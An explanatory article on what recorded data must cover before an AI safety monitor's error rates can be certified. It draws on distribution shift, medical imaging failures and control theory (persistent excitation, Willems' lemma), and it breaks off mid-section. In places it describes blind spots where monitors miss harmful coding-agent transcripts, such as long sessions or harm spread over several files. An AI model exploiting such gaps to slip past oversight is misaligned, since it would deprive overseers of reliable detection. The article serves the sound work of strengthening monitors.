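# How well past behavior data must cover future conditions to certify an AI safety monitor

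## What a monitor's certificate rests on

A safety monitor is a device or model that watches an AI system's inputs, internal states or actions and flags dangerous ones. Companies run monitors on chatbots to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and on coding agents (AI systems that write and execute software on their own) to catch actions such as leaking a password. Before relying on a monitor, people test it on recorded behavior and count its mistakes. The record is finite, but the monitor has to work on behavior that nobody has recorded yet. Control engineers and statisticians have long studied what a record must contain for conclusions drawn from it to hold under new conditions, and their results are relevant to language-model monitors too.

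Many monitors are themselves language models, which read a transcript (the log of what the agent read, wrote and did) and return a verdict. A probe takes less computation. It is a small classifier applied to the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for cyberattacks. The probe gives each prompt a score, and a score above a chosen threshold can trigger a safeguard. The team chose the threshold that minimized a weighted combination of the probe's errors on labelled examples, which are prompts whose correct verdict is already known. Labelled examples used to set a threshold or to state an error rate are called calibration data.

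*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines two error rates for a monitor. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Either rate means little alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them containing misbehavior, and for most of the models fewer misses went with more false alarms. Both rates also depend on the collection of cases used to measure them, so the same monitor with the same threshold can have quite different error rates on another collection.

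### Claim, data and assumptions

A certificate is a claim about a monitor or an AI system, together with the data and assumptions that support it. For example, the claim might be "This monitor misses at most 4% of harmful transcripts", and the data might be a thousand labelled transcripts with the monitor's verdict on each. Without assumptions, the data show only how many mistakes the monitor made on those thousand transcripts. Supporting the claim also requires assuming that the labels are right and that harmful transcripts in deployment will resemble the tested ones.

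Safety engineers write a larger document of the same kind, called a safety case, and a monitor's certificate would be one component of it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition on which the argument and evidence must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". It also notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The notation that engineers use makes assumptions hard to overlook. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), for example, attaches an assumption to the argument as a separate side-claim that critics can find and challenge.

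One weak assumption can limit confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of a safety case with seven components, treating them as independent and requiring all of them to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. The same reasoning applies to a monitor's certificate. If its claim depends on deployment resembling the test, and a reviewer sees only an 80% chance of that, the test cannot justify more than 80% confidence in the claim, however many transcripts the testers add.

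An evaluation of the AI system itself has the same form. A model scores well on a set of legal questions (the data), and its developer concludes that it can do legal research (the claim). Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that such scores fit several descriptions equally well. The model may have general skill in legal reasoning, or it may only be good at answering questions that come with the relevant text. Both descriptions predict the same results on the benchmark but different results on a research memo that requires finding current law, so choosing between them takes an assumption or other data. The choice matters in practice. Reynolds recounts that vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations based on how they had built the tools, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

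The score itself involves a smaller version of this step. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy concerns a broader population of similar ones. Someone still has to decide which questions are similar enough to belong to that population.

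### A monitor tested on short transcripts

Suppose developers test a coding agent's monitor on 1,000 harmful transcripts, all shorter than 50,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process). The monitor misses 20 of them, a miss rate of 2%. After release, 5% of the harmful transcripts are longer than 50,000 tokens.

If the 1,000 transcripts are a random sample of the short harmful transcripts that deployment produces, the monitor's miss rate on short harmful transcripts lies, with 95% confidence, between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The test does not measure the false alarm rate, because the developers ran no harmless transcripts. It also does not measure the miss rate on long harmful transcripts, so the monitor could catch all of them or miss all of them. Even if the miss rate on short transcripts is exactly 2%, the miss rate across all of deployment could therefore be anywhere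 from 1.9% to 6.9%.

The claim that length makes no difference is an assumption about the monitor that cannot be tested with the 1,000 transcripts. It may be true of some monitors, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalize poorly to long ones, where harmful content can fill a small part of the text and averaging scores across the text dilutes its signal.

Short and long sessions are probably different regimes for this monitor, where a regime is a set of operating conditions under which a system behaves in a broadly similar way. The data's support is the set of conditions that the process that generates the data produces with positive probability. For conditions that vary continuously, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support as the set of points for which every surrounding open region, however small,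 has positive probability. If the developers recorded only sessions below 50,000 tokens, long sessions lie outside the support, and recording more sessions by the same method would never produce one.

Whether this gap matters depends on the operational domain, the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference between domain and data with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, so the safety claims don't cover it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the detector may not have learned it from the handful of training images that show it. If the coding agent's developer declares a domain that includes sessions of any length, part of the safety claim has no data to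 support it. Data coverage is the degree to which a dataset contains the conditions its certificate applies to. The developer could raise it by collecting long transcripts, or by stopping every session at 50,000 tokens so that the domain shrinks to fit the data.

### Three ways deployment can differ from the data

A distribution shift is any difference between the process that generated the data and the one that generates inputs in deployment. Long transcripts are only one example, and the other kinds need different fixes.

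The mildest difference between testing and deployment is a change in how often known conditions occur. Suppose that in 800 of the 1,000 test transcripts the agent caused harm with a single command, and the monitor missed 4 of these (0.5%). In the other 200, the agent spread the harm over several files, and the monitor missed 16 (8%). If half of the harmful transcripts in deployment are multi-file, the overall miss rate rises from 2% to 4.25%, even though the monitor's miss rate for each type is unchanged. A developer who knows the new proportions can compute this figure from the old data by giving the 200 multi-file transcripts more weight.

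Reweighting can't help with conditions missing from the data, because there are no examples to weight. The sessions above 50,000 tokens are such a case, and real agents are drifting toward longer sessions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time for its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Minutes are only a rough proxy for tokens, but a test set built from typical October sessions would have contained little that resembled the longest sessions in January.

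In the remaining kind of shift, the conditions stay the same but the correct answer changes. Suppose the company lets its agent copy log files to an outside server, so the testers label transcripts of this as harmless and the monitor correctly lets them pass. If the company then forbids the practice, the monitor still lets these transcripts pass, and each is now a miss. If they make up a tenth of all harmful transcripts and the monitor still misses 2% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 11.8%. The transcripts look the same as before, so somebody has to label them again under the new rule to reveal the change.

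Statisticians usually call a change in the inputs covariate shift, whether it alters the frequency of known conditions or introduces new ones, and they call a change in the correct answers concept shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, draw the finer distinction and measure how much each kind of shift contributes to a loss of accuracy. One of their examples is a model that predicts employment from census data. Trained in West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To explain such a drop, they construct a shared distribution *S*, concentrated on conditions that are common both in the data (*P*) and in deployment (*Q*). Write *R<sub>P</sub>* and *R<sub>Q</sub>* for the model's expected error at a given condition under each process, and *E* for an average over conditions. The rise in error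 then splits exactly:

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The difference *E<sub>S</sub>*[*R<sub>P</sub>*] − *E<sub>P</sub>*[*R<sub>P</sub>*] is large when deployment has more of the familiar but difficult cases, such as people from groups that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The term *E<sub>S</sub>*[*R<sub>Q</sub>* − *R<sub>P</sub>*] reflects changes in the correct answers for similar inputs, as when people with the same demographics have different odds of employment in Maryland than in West Virginia. The term *E<sub>Q</sub>*[*R<sub>Q</sub>*] − *E<sub>S</sub>*[*R<sub>Q</sub>*] comes from people whose demographics were rare or absent in the training data. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between the two covariate terms is somewhat arbitrary. Their method also groups rare conditions with absent ones, which is reasonable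 for diagnosing a drop once deployment data exist. But a certificate has to hold before deployment, and for that purpose there is a large difference between having a few examples of a condition and having none.

The comparison covers only shared conditions, for a reason that Chen and Xia make precise. Outside the support, the data do not determine the correct answer, so the average change in the answer there can take any value. For example, short transcripts alone cannot determine whether the right verdict on long ones has changed. Bounding the error outside the support requires a further assumption, such as that similar conditions have similar answers.

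Real shifts seldom happen one at a time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) reports that shifts in medicine occur in combination more often than not, and that a remedy designed for one kind of shift cannot deal with a mixture. A new release of the coding agent could easily bring longer sessions and more multi-file changes in the same week that the security policy is revised.

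### Why size and averages mislead

If the developers tested 100,000 short transcripts and again found a miss rate of 2%, the uncertainty on that figure would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point either way, but they would know no more about long transcripts than before. Reynolds makes the same point about benchmarks, where adding questions written to the same narrow rule may not help distinguish between any of the rival explanations of a high score.

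Partial data coverage can be worse than it looks even when the data leave nothing out entirely. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses, was off by 4.2. The error of a survey average, they show, is a product of three factors:

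$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

Here *n* is the number of responses, *N* the size of the population and *σ* the spread of the answers. The factor *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With 250,000 responses from roughly 250 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 moves an estimate near 50% by some 16 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people, though its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows more generally that in close elections, if the correlation and the sampled fraction stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of *n*. A monitor's test set can have the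 same problem when transcripts that are hard to judge are also less likely to be included, as when testers discard sessions too long to label by hand.

Suppose the developers sample correctly, drawing 1,000 harmful transcripts at random from deployment, and 50 of them are long. The monitor misses 19 of the 950 short transcripts and 25 of the 50 long ones. Its overall miss rate is 4.4%, which would satisfy a limit of 5%, even though it misses half of the long transcripts.

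A medical imaging study measured figures close to these. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a hip-fracture detector that missed 1.9% of 643 fractures. The detector missed 10% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle and 8.9% of the 81 in the neck of the femur. Because these groups were small, their failures had little effect on the overall miss rate.

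A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays showed a more dangerous pattern. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 on patients without one. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

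The obvious remedy is to report a separate error rate for each regime. Kramár and colleagues list nine for their probe, including misses on short attacks, long attacks and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. But a developer can only separate regimes that somebody has thought to label. Session length is easy to record, whereas the chest drains in the X-ray dataset had no label, and a radiologist found the pattern by looking through the model's mistakes.

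## Persistent excitation and what past data reveal about a linear system

For linear systems, engineers can calculate whether a record is varied enough without labelling any regimes. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. The state is the set of numbers that summarizes everything about the past that still affects the future, such as the position and speed of a cart. Linear systems are far simpler than language models, but they show exactly how a long record can fit both a safe system and a dangerous one, and what is needed to distinguish them.

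### A record that fits two systems

Suppose a tank of water is *x* degrees warmer than the room, and a dial on the tank has the setting *u*. Every minute the temperature changes according to

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

The true values are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, so the tank keeps half of its extra warmth and gains one degree per unit on the dial. The engineers know neither value. They leave the dial at 1 and record the temperature for a thousand minutes. It stays at 2 degrees throughout, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

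The same record fits every pair with 2*a* + *b* = 2, including *a* = 1.1 and *b* = −0.2. A tank with those values would be unstable, and a thousand minutes of data cannot rule it out. If a draught cooled the true tank by a hundredth of a degree, that gap would halve every minute. In the unstable tank, it would grow by 10% every minute and pass one degree within 50 minutes.

A single minute with a different input can distinguish the true tank from the unstable one. When the engineers turn the dial to 2, the true tank warms to 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 degrees, whereas the unstable one would cool to 1.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.8 degrees. The reading of 3 gives a second equation, 2*a* + 2*b* = 3, and only *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 satisfy both equations.

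### Persistent excitation of order *k*

Engineers met this problem in system identification, which estimates a system's equations from measured inputs and outputs, and in adaptive control, where a controller keeps revising such estimates while it runs. According to Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, both fields came to regard persistent excitation as a fundamental property in the 1970s. In the classical sense, a signal *w* is persistently exciting if it varies in every direction by at least a minimum amount during every stretch of some fixed length *T*. In symbols, there is a positive number *α* such that

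$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^\top \succeq \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under this condition the estimates converge exponentially to the true values. It has to hold at all times because an adaptive controller runs indefinitely.

A certificate rests on a finite record, and the control theorist Jan Willems and his colleagues introduced a definition for that case in 2005. It arranges a record of *T* inputs in a Hankel matrix *H<sub>k</sub>*(*u*), whose columns are all the windows of *k* consecutive inputs. For a record of six inputs and *k* = 3, the matrix has four columns:

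$$H_3(u)=\begin{bmatrix} u_1&u_2&u_3&u_4\\ u_2&u_3&u_4&u_5\\ u_3&u_4&u_5&u_6\end{bmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. If each input *u*(*t*) consists of *m* numbers, the matrix has *mk* rows, and the input is persistently exciting of order *k* when the rank equals *mk*. This means that no weighted sum of the numbers in *k* consecutive inputs, with fixed weights that are not all zero, stays zero throughout the record.

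The constant dial setting fails this test at order 2, and the varied one passes:

$$H_2(1,1,1,\dots)=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&\cdots\\1&1&\cdots\end{bmatrix}\qquad H_2(1,1,2)=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank 1 no matter how many columns the engineers add, because its two rows are identical. The right matrix has rank 2.

The definition also implies a minimum amount of data. A matrix can only have full row rank if it has at least as many columns as rows. *H<sub>k</sub>* has *T* − *k* + 1 columns and *mk* rows, so *T* − *k* + 1 ≥ *mk*, which rearranges to

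$$T\ge (m+1)k-1$$

For one input and order 2, the sequence must have at least three steps, as 1, 1, 2 does. Suitable inputs are easy to produce. Yang and Lee (2026), in *A note on input signal generators*, point out that for a single input, each sine wave with a new frequency adds two to the order, so three sine waves give order 6. They also prove that a sequence of *T* independent random numbers, drawn uniformly from an interval, almost surely has the highest order its length permits.

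### Willems' fundamental lemma

The 2005 result that engineers now call the fundamental lemma states what a persistently exciting record buys. van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, prove it for systems of the form

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+Du(t)$$

Here *x* has *n* components, *u* has *m*, and *y* is the measured output. The lemma has several conditions:

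- The system is linear.
- It is time-invariant, meaning that the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* stay the same.
- It is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer the state from any value to any other.
- The measurements contain no noise.
- The recorded input is persistently exciting of order *n* + *L*, where *L* is the length of the windows of interest.

Under these conditions, the system can produce a window of *L* inputs *ū* and outputs *ȳ* if and only if there is a list of weights *g* with

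$$\begin{bmatrix}\bar u\\ \bar y\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}H_L(u)\\ H_L(y)\end{bmatrix}g$$

In other words, a window of *L* steps is possible exactly when it is a weighted sum of recorded windows. One recorded trajectory is then enough to determine everything the system can do over *L* steps, including how it responds to inputs that nobody has tried.

Half of the lemma follows from linearity, because scaling or adding possible windows gives another possible window. The other half holds because the initial state and the *L* inputs completely determine a window. If the recorded combinations of initial state and inputs are varied enough, then for any possible window, some weighted sum of recorded windows has the same initial state and inputs, and therefore the same outputs.

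The order must be *n* + *L*, even though the windows are only *L* steps long, because the inputs must also move the state around. The proof by van Waarde and colleagues shows why the extra *n* is needed. Suppose the record lacked variety, so that some weighted sum of the state and the next *L* inputs, with weights not all zero, was zero at every moment. The system's equations turn this relation at time *t* + 1 into one between the state at time *t* and the next *L* + 1 inputs. Doing this *n* times gives, with the original relation, *n* + 1 relations between the same state and the next *n* + *L* inputs. Persistent excitation of order *n* + *L* rules out any relation among the inputs alone, so at most *n* of these relations can be independent, one for each component of the state, and the *n* + 1 relations must be dependent. Working backwards through them shows that the weights on the inputs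 are all zero and that no input ever affects the remaining combination of state components. A controllable system has no such combination, so the record cannot have lacked variety.

The tank has one state and one input, and windows of length 1 are enough to determine *a* and *b* when the engineers record the state itself. The lemma therefore requires persistent excitation of order 2, the test that the constant dial failed. For a system with ten states and two inputs, and windows of 20 steps, the order is 30 and the record needs at least 3 × 30 − 1 = 89 steps.

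The data can come from several separate records. As van Waarde and colleagues note, normal operation may be too uneventful for any single archived record to reveal a system's dynamics, but several together can be varied enough. They place the Hankel matrices of all the records side by side and require the combined matrix to have full row rank. In one of their examples, missing samples break a record into pieces of 5, 6 and 6 steps, which together are just enough to identify a system with two states. Each piece must be at least *n* + *L* steps long. For the ten-state system, 60 records of 30 steps could be enough, but records of 29 steps would add no columns to the matrix, however many there were.

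Other work relaxes the conditions on the system. The original lemma fails for systems with a constant offset. If the tank gained 3 extra degrees every minute, doubling a recorded window would also double the offset, and the tank could not produce the result. *From Time Series to Affine Systems* (2025) introduces a new excitation condition for systems with such offsets. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) covers nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described with a larger set of variables. *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems?* (2022) treats systems with random disturbances and lists further variants. These extensions still assume a known structure, and the data cannot replace that assumption.

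### A monitor that compares new behavior with the record

Engineers could use the lemma to monitor a machine by recording windows of its inputs and outputs while it is healthy, then accepting a new window only if a weighted sum of the recorded ones reproduces it. In *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) develop a fault detector of this kind and remark that few researchers have used the lemma for fault detection. Their detector finds the weighted sum closest to the new window and measures abnormality by the distance between them. They assume that the machine had no faults during the recording and that its input was persistently exciting.

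Real measurements contain disturbances, which shift the recorded windows slightly in every direction, so the rule applied literally would accept anything. Li and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the data vary along them, and treat only the strong directions as healthy behavior. This makes good excitation even more important, because a healthy direction along which the data barely vary can look like a disturbance.

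The tank shows what happens without excitation. A window consists of the temperature, the dial setting and the next temperature. The thousand minutes at rest contain only the window (2, 1, 2), so the monitor accepts only multiples of it. When an operator turns the dial to 2, a healthy tank produces (2, 2, 3). A tank whose fault has changed its parameters to 1.1 and −0.2 produces (2, 2, 1.8). The distance from each of these two windows to the nearest acceptable window is as follows.

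| Dial settings in the record | Distance of the healthy window | Distance of the faulty window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the constant record, the monitor gives both windows the same score, and every dial adjustment on a healthy tank causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 1 would stop this false alarm, but the monitor would then also miss the fault. With the varied record, any threshold between 0 and 0.8 separates the two windows.

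A monitor could instead predict the next temperature and compare it with the measurement. Any pair with 2*a* + *b* = 2 fits the constant record, so the prediction for a dial setting of 2 is 2 + *b*, which can be any number. A standard least-squares program would still return an answer, typically the fitting pair with the smallest *a*² + *b*². That pair is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, which predicts 2.4 degrees. The 2.4 comes from the program's rule for breaking ties and has no basis in the tank's physics.

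Even with a well-excited record, a monitor can miss the fault. If the fault occurs while the dial stays at 1, the temperature stays at 2 until something disturbs it. A healthy tank produces the same window of readings, so a monitor that receives only the dial and temperature readings can't detect the fault during that time. It can distinguish the faulty tank from a healthy one only if the readings vary during operation as well as in the record.

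### How much variation noise calls for

The rank test can only pass or fail, which is a serious weakness when the data are noisy. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) calls the restriction to noise-free data a major drawback of the original result, because noise can raise the rank of the data matrix and add windows that the system could never produce.

If the engineers turn the dial from 1 to 1.001 instead of to 2, the sequence 1, 1, 1.001 passes the rank test at order 2. The true tank warms to 2.001 degrees. If the thermometer reads 0.0012 degrees too low, the engineers see 1.9998, and solving the two equations gives them *a* = 1.1 and *b* = −0.2, which is the unstable tank. If they had turned the dial to 2, the same error would have given *a* = 0.5006 and *b* = 0.9988.

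Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022), in *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, replace the rank test with a measure of how strong the variation is. They require

$$H_k(u)\,H_k(u)^\top\succeq K$$

for a chosen positive definite matrix *K*, which sets a minimum amount of variation for each direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the left side gives the variation in the weakest direction. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 it is about 0.15, and for 1, 1, 1.001 it is about 0.00000025.

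Berberich and colleagues also derive a bound on how much of the input's variation reaches the state. The state varies more in directions that the input can easily influence, so an evenly varied input can still produce an unevenly varied record. The bound depends on the system's parameters, so engineers who don't yet know the system cannot calculate it in advance, but they can measure the variation in the record afterwards.

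### When the condition is necessary

The lemma shows that persistent excitation of order *n* + *L* is sufficient. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) proves that it is also necessary if the input has to work for every controllable system with *n* states and every initial state. For any input of lower order, the paper constructs a controllable system and an initial state for which the record misses some of the system's behavior. The tank at rest under a constant dial setting is a simple example.

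An input of lower order may be enough for a particular system. Shakouri and colleagues give the example of a system that outputs each input two steps later. The inputs 1, 0, 0 are enough to determine all its possible pairs of simultaneous input and output, whatever the initial state. The lemma would require an input of order 3, which takes at least five steps. But relying on the shorter input requires already knowing that the system is of this kind.

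Yang and Lee show that the bad cases are rare for systems with one input and one output. Recovering the full behavior of a system with *n* states normally takes an input of order 2*n* + 1 and a record of 4*n* + 1 steps. For almost all systems and initial states, a simpler input and 3*n* + 1 steps are enough, which for ten states means 31 steps instead of 41. Exceptional initial states still exist, but a state drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one.

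The states of a working machine are not random draws, however, so an initial state that is exceptional mathematically can still be the usual one in a plant that has been running for a while. If the tank starts at 0 degrees with the dial at 1, its temperature goes 0, 1, 1.5, and the engineers can read off *b* = 1 and *a* + *b* = 1.5. With the dial held at 1, the data determine both *a* and *b* unless the tank starts at exactly 2 degrees. But because the tank is stable, it approaches 2 degrees under this constant input, and after 20 minutes it is within two millionths of a degree.

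With several inputs, the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions is larger. Borghesi and colleagues study a stable system with seven states and three inputs, for which the standard sufficient condition requires the input to vary in 24 directions. Five sine waves, divided among the three inputs, varied in only 10 directions and still excited all the states and inputs. In another example, an input that depended partly on the system's state and fell one order short of the sufficient condition did not excite all the states and inputs.

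### Informative data

Identifying *a* and *b* answers every question about the tank, but a certificate usually makes only one claim. van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, start from the claim. Take an assumed class of systems, and within it the set Σ<sub>D</sub> of all systems that could have generated the data. Let Σ<sub>P</sub> be the set of systems in the class that have the property in question. The data are informative for the property if

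$$\Sigma_{D}\subseteq\Sigma_{P}$$

that is, if every system consistent with the data has the property. When even one consistent system lacks it, the data cannot support the claim, since that system might be the real one.

The thousand minutes at rest are informative for the claim that the tank stays at 2 degrees as long as the dial stays at 1 and nothing disturbs it, because every pair with 2*a* + *b* = 2 has that property. They are not informative for stability, because the data also fit *a* = 1.1 and *b* = −0.2, which is an unstable system.

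Very little data can be informative for a strong claim. Suppose the engineers record one minute in which the tank starts at 2 degrees, the dial is at −1 and the temperature falls to 0. This record fits every pair with *b* = 2*a*, including unstable ones, so it does not identify the tank. But if a controller always sets the dial to −0.5*x*, the next temperature is *ax* − 0.5*bx*, which is zero for all those pairs. The engineers can certify this controller without knowing whether the tank is stable by itself.

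The 2019 paper has a two-state example that works the same way. The true system is unstable:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\1&0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

The record contains three states, (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, 1), and the input was −1 at both steps. The matrices have six unknown entries, and each step supplies two equations, so two numbers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> remain free. Every consistent system follows the true equations plus an extra term:

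$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)+\big(x_1(t)+0.5\,x_2(t)+u(t)\big)\begin{bmatrix}a_1\\a_2\end{bmatrix}$$

The sum in brackets was zero at both recorded steps, which is why the record says nothing about *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>.

Now choose a feedback rule that reproduces the recorded inputs at the recorded states. It must return −1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0.5, 1), and the only linear rule that does so is *u* = −*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>. Writing *K* for its weights (−1, −0.5), the system under this rule follows

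$$A+BK=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\1&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The rule keeps the sum in brackets at zero, so the free numbers drop out and every system consistent with the data behaves identically. The eigenvalues of this matrix have size 0.87, which is below 1, so any deviation dies out. Three recorded states are enough to stabilize the system, even though they are not enough to identify it. The first two states point in different directions, so any state is a weighted sum of them. The record shows where the system goes from each of these two states under the input that the rule prescribes.

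Other claims require data that reveal much more about the system. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that if a system has no inputs, data can establish its stability only if they identify the system completely. Essentially the same is true of finding the controller that minimizes a quadratic cost, because the best controller generally differs between systems consistent with the data.

Whether the data suffice also depends on the exact claim. Suppose a one-state system starts at 0, receives the input 1 and moves to 1. Then *b* = 1, but *a* could be anything. For each value of *a*, some feedback rule *u* = *Kx* stabilizes the system, so the data are informative for the claim that a stabilizing rule exists. But *a* = 1 requires a *K* between −2 and 0, and *a* = −1 requires one between 0 and 2. No single rule works for both, so the data cannot certify any particular rule.

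Noise enlarges the set of systems consistent with the data, but the claim may still hold for all of them. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023), a later review, covers data with bounded disturbances. Suppose an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 degrees acts on the tank every minute. The readings of 2 and 3 degrees for dial settings of 1 and 2 are then consistent with any *a* between 0.35 and 0.65. Every value in that range is stable, so the data remain informative for stability. If the engineers had only turned the dial from 1 to 1.01, the same disturbance would have made the data consistent with unstable values too.

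### What prior knowledge contributes

Facts about the system can take the place of data. Suppose the engineers learn that the dial controls a heater, so *b* is positive, and that the heater adds less than 4 degrees per unit. The record at rest requires *a* = 1 − *b*/2, so *a* must lie between −1 and 1. The same thousand uneventful minutes are now informative for stability.

Only some prior knowledge about a system reduces the data needed to stabilize it. Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability*, compare two properties that engineers can often infer from a system's structure. A system is stabilizable if some feedback rule can make it stable; controllability is a stronger property. In one of their examples, the second of two state components is zero throughout the record. The data show that the input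 does not affect this component, but not whether a disturbance to it would grow or fade, so no feedback rule is certain to work. If engineers know that the system is stabilizable, they can conclude that any such disturbance would fade and that the rule *u* = −*x*<sub>1</sub> is enough. Shakouri and colleagues prove that knowing a system is controllable, by contrast, never reduces the data needed for stabilization, because any rule that stabilizes all the controllable systems consistent with the data also stabilizes the uncontrollable ones.

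How much data coverage a certificate needs therefore depends on the claim and on what is already known about the system. A certificate that uses prior knowledge is only as reliable as that knowledge. If the dial actually controlled a cooling valve, the record at rest would be the same, but the claim of stability could be false.

### Which assumptions fail for a language model

A coding agent built on a language model violates most of the lemma's conditions. It is not linear, because transcripts cannot be added together, and even for the numbers inside the model, the response to a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of the responses. It is not time-invariant, because developers update the model, its tools and its instructions. The required order of excitation depends on the number of state components, which keeps growing because everything in the lengthening transcript can affect the agent's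 next action. There is also little reason to expect controllability, which would mean that suitable prompts could steer the agent into every possible internal state.

Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and one different token early in a session can lead an agent to take an entirely different series of actions. A small error term added to the output can describe the noise in a thermometer's readings, but it would not describe this variation. Testers also control only some of the agent's inputs, since the rest come from users, websites and the agent's own earlier actions.

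A developer could still convert transcripts into lists of numbers and compute the rank of the resulting matrix. A high rank would mean that the transcripts vary in many directions, but without the lemma's assumptions it would not show that they determine the agent's behavior on new transcripts. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods with a similar trade-off between assumptions and guarantees. Some methods can guarantee stability when they compute a controller directly from data that pass a rank test, but they assume that the system is linear or that its nonlinear behavior is built from known functions. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, assumes almost nothing about the system's dynamics, and the review lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

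The definition of informative data does not depend on linearity, so it still applies. If the assumed class contains every possible monitor, a test on short transcripts is not informative for any useful limit on the miss rate for long ones. Developers can change that only by collecting long transcripts or by justifying a smaller class, much as knowledge of the heater ruled out the unstable tanks. For nonlinear systems, a common way to narrow the class is to assume a limit on how much behavior can change between similar conditions.

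## Certifying the space between data points

Suppose the engineers can no longer assume the tank is linear. With the dial at zero, the next temperature is some unknown function *F* of the current one. They test starting temperatures from 0 to 10 degrees above the room, in 1-degree steps, and each time the tank loses half of its extra warmth within a minute. The eleven readings fit *F*(*x*) = 0.5*x*. They also fit a tank with a faulty relay that turns on the heater between 4.4 and 4.6 degrees and adds up to 20 degrees. The responses at 4 and 5 degrees would determine the response at 4.5 in a linear system, but not in a nonlinear one. Closer readings could still miss a fault in a narrower range.

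To conclude anything about the temperatures in between, the engineers have to assume a limit on how sharply *F* can change. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number *L* such that

$$|F(x)-F(y)|\le L\,|x-y|\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y$$

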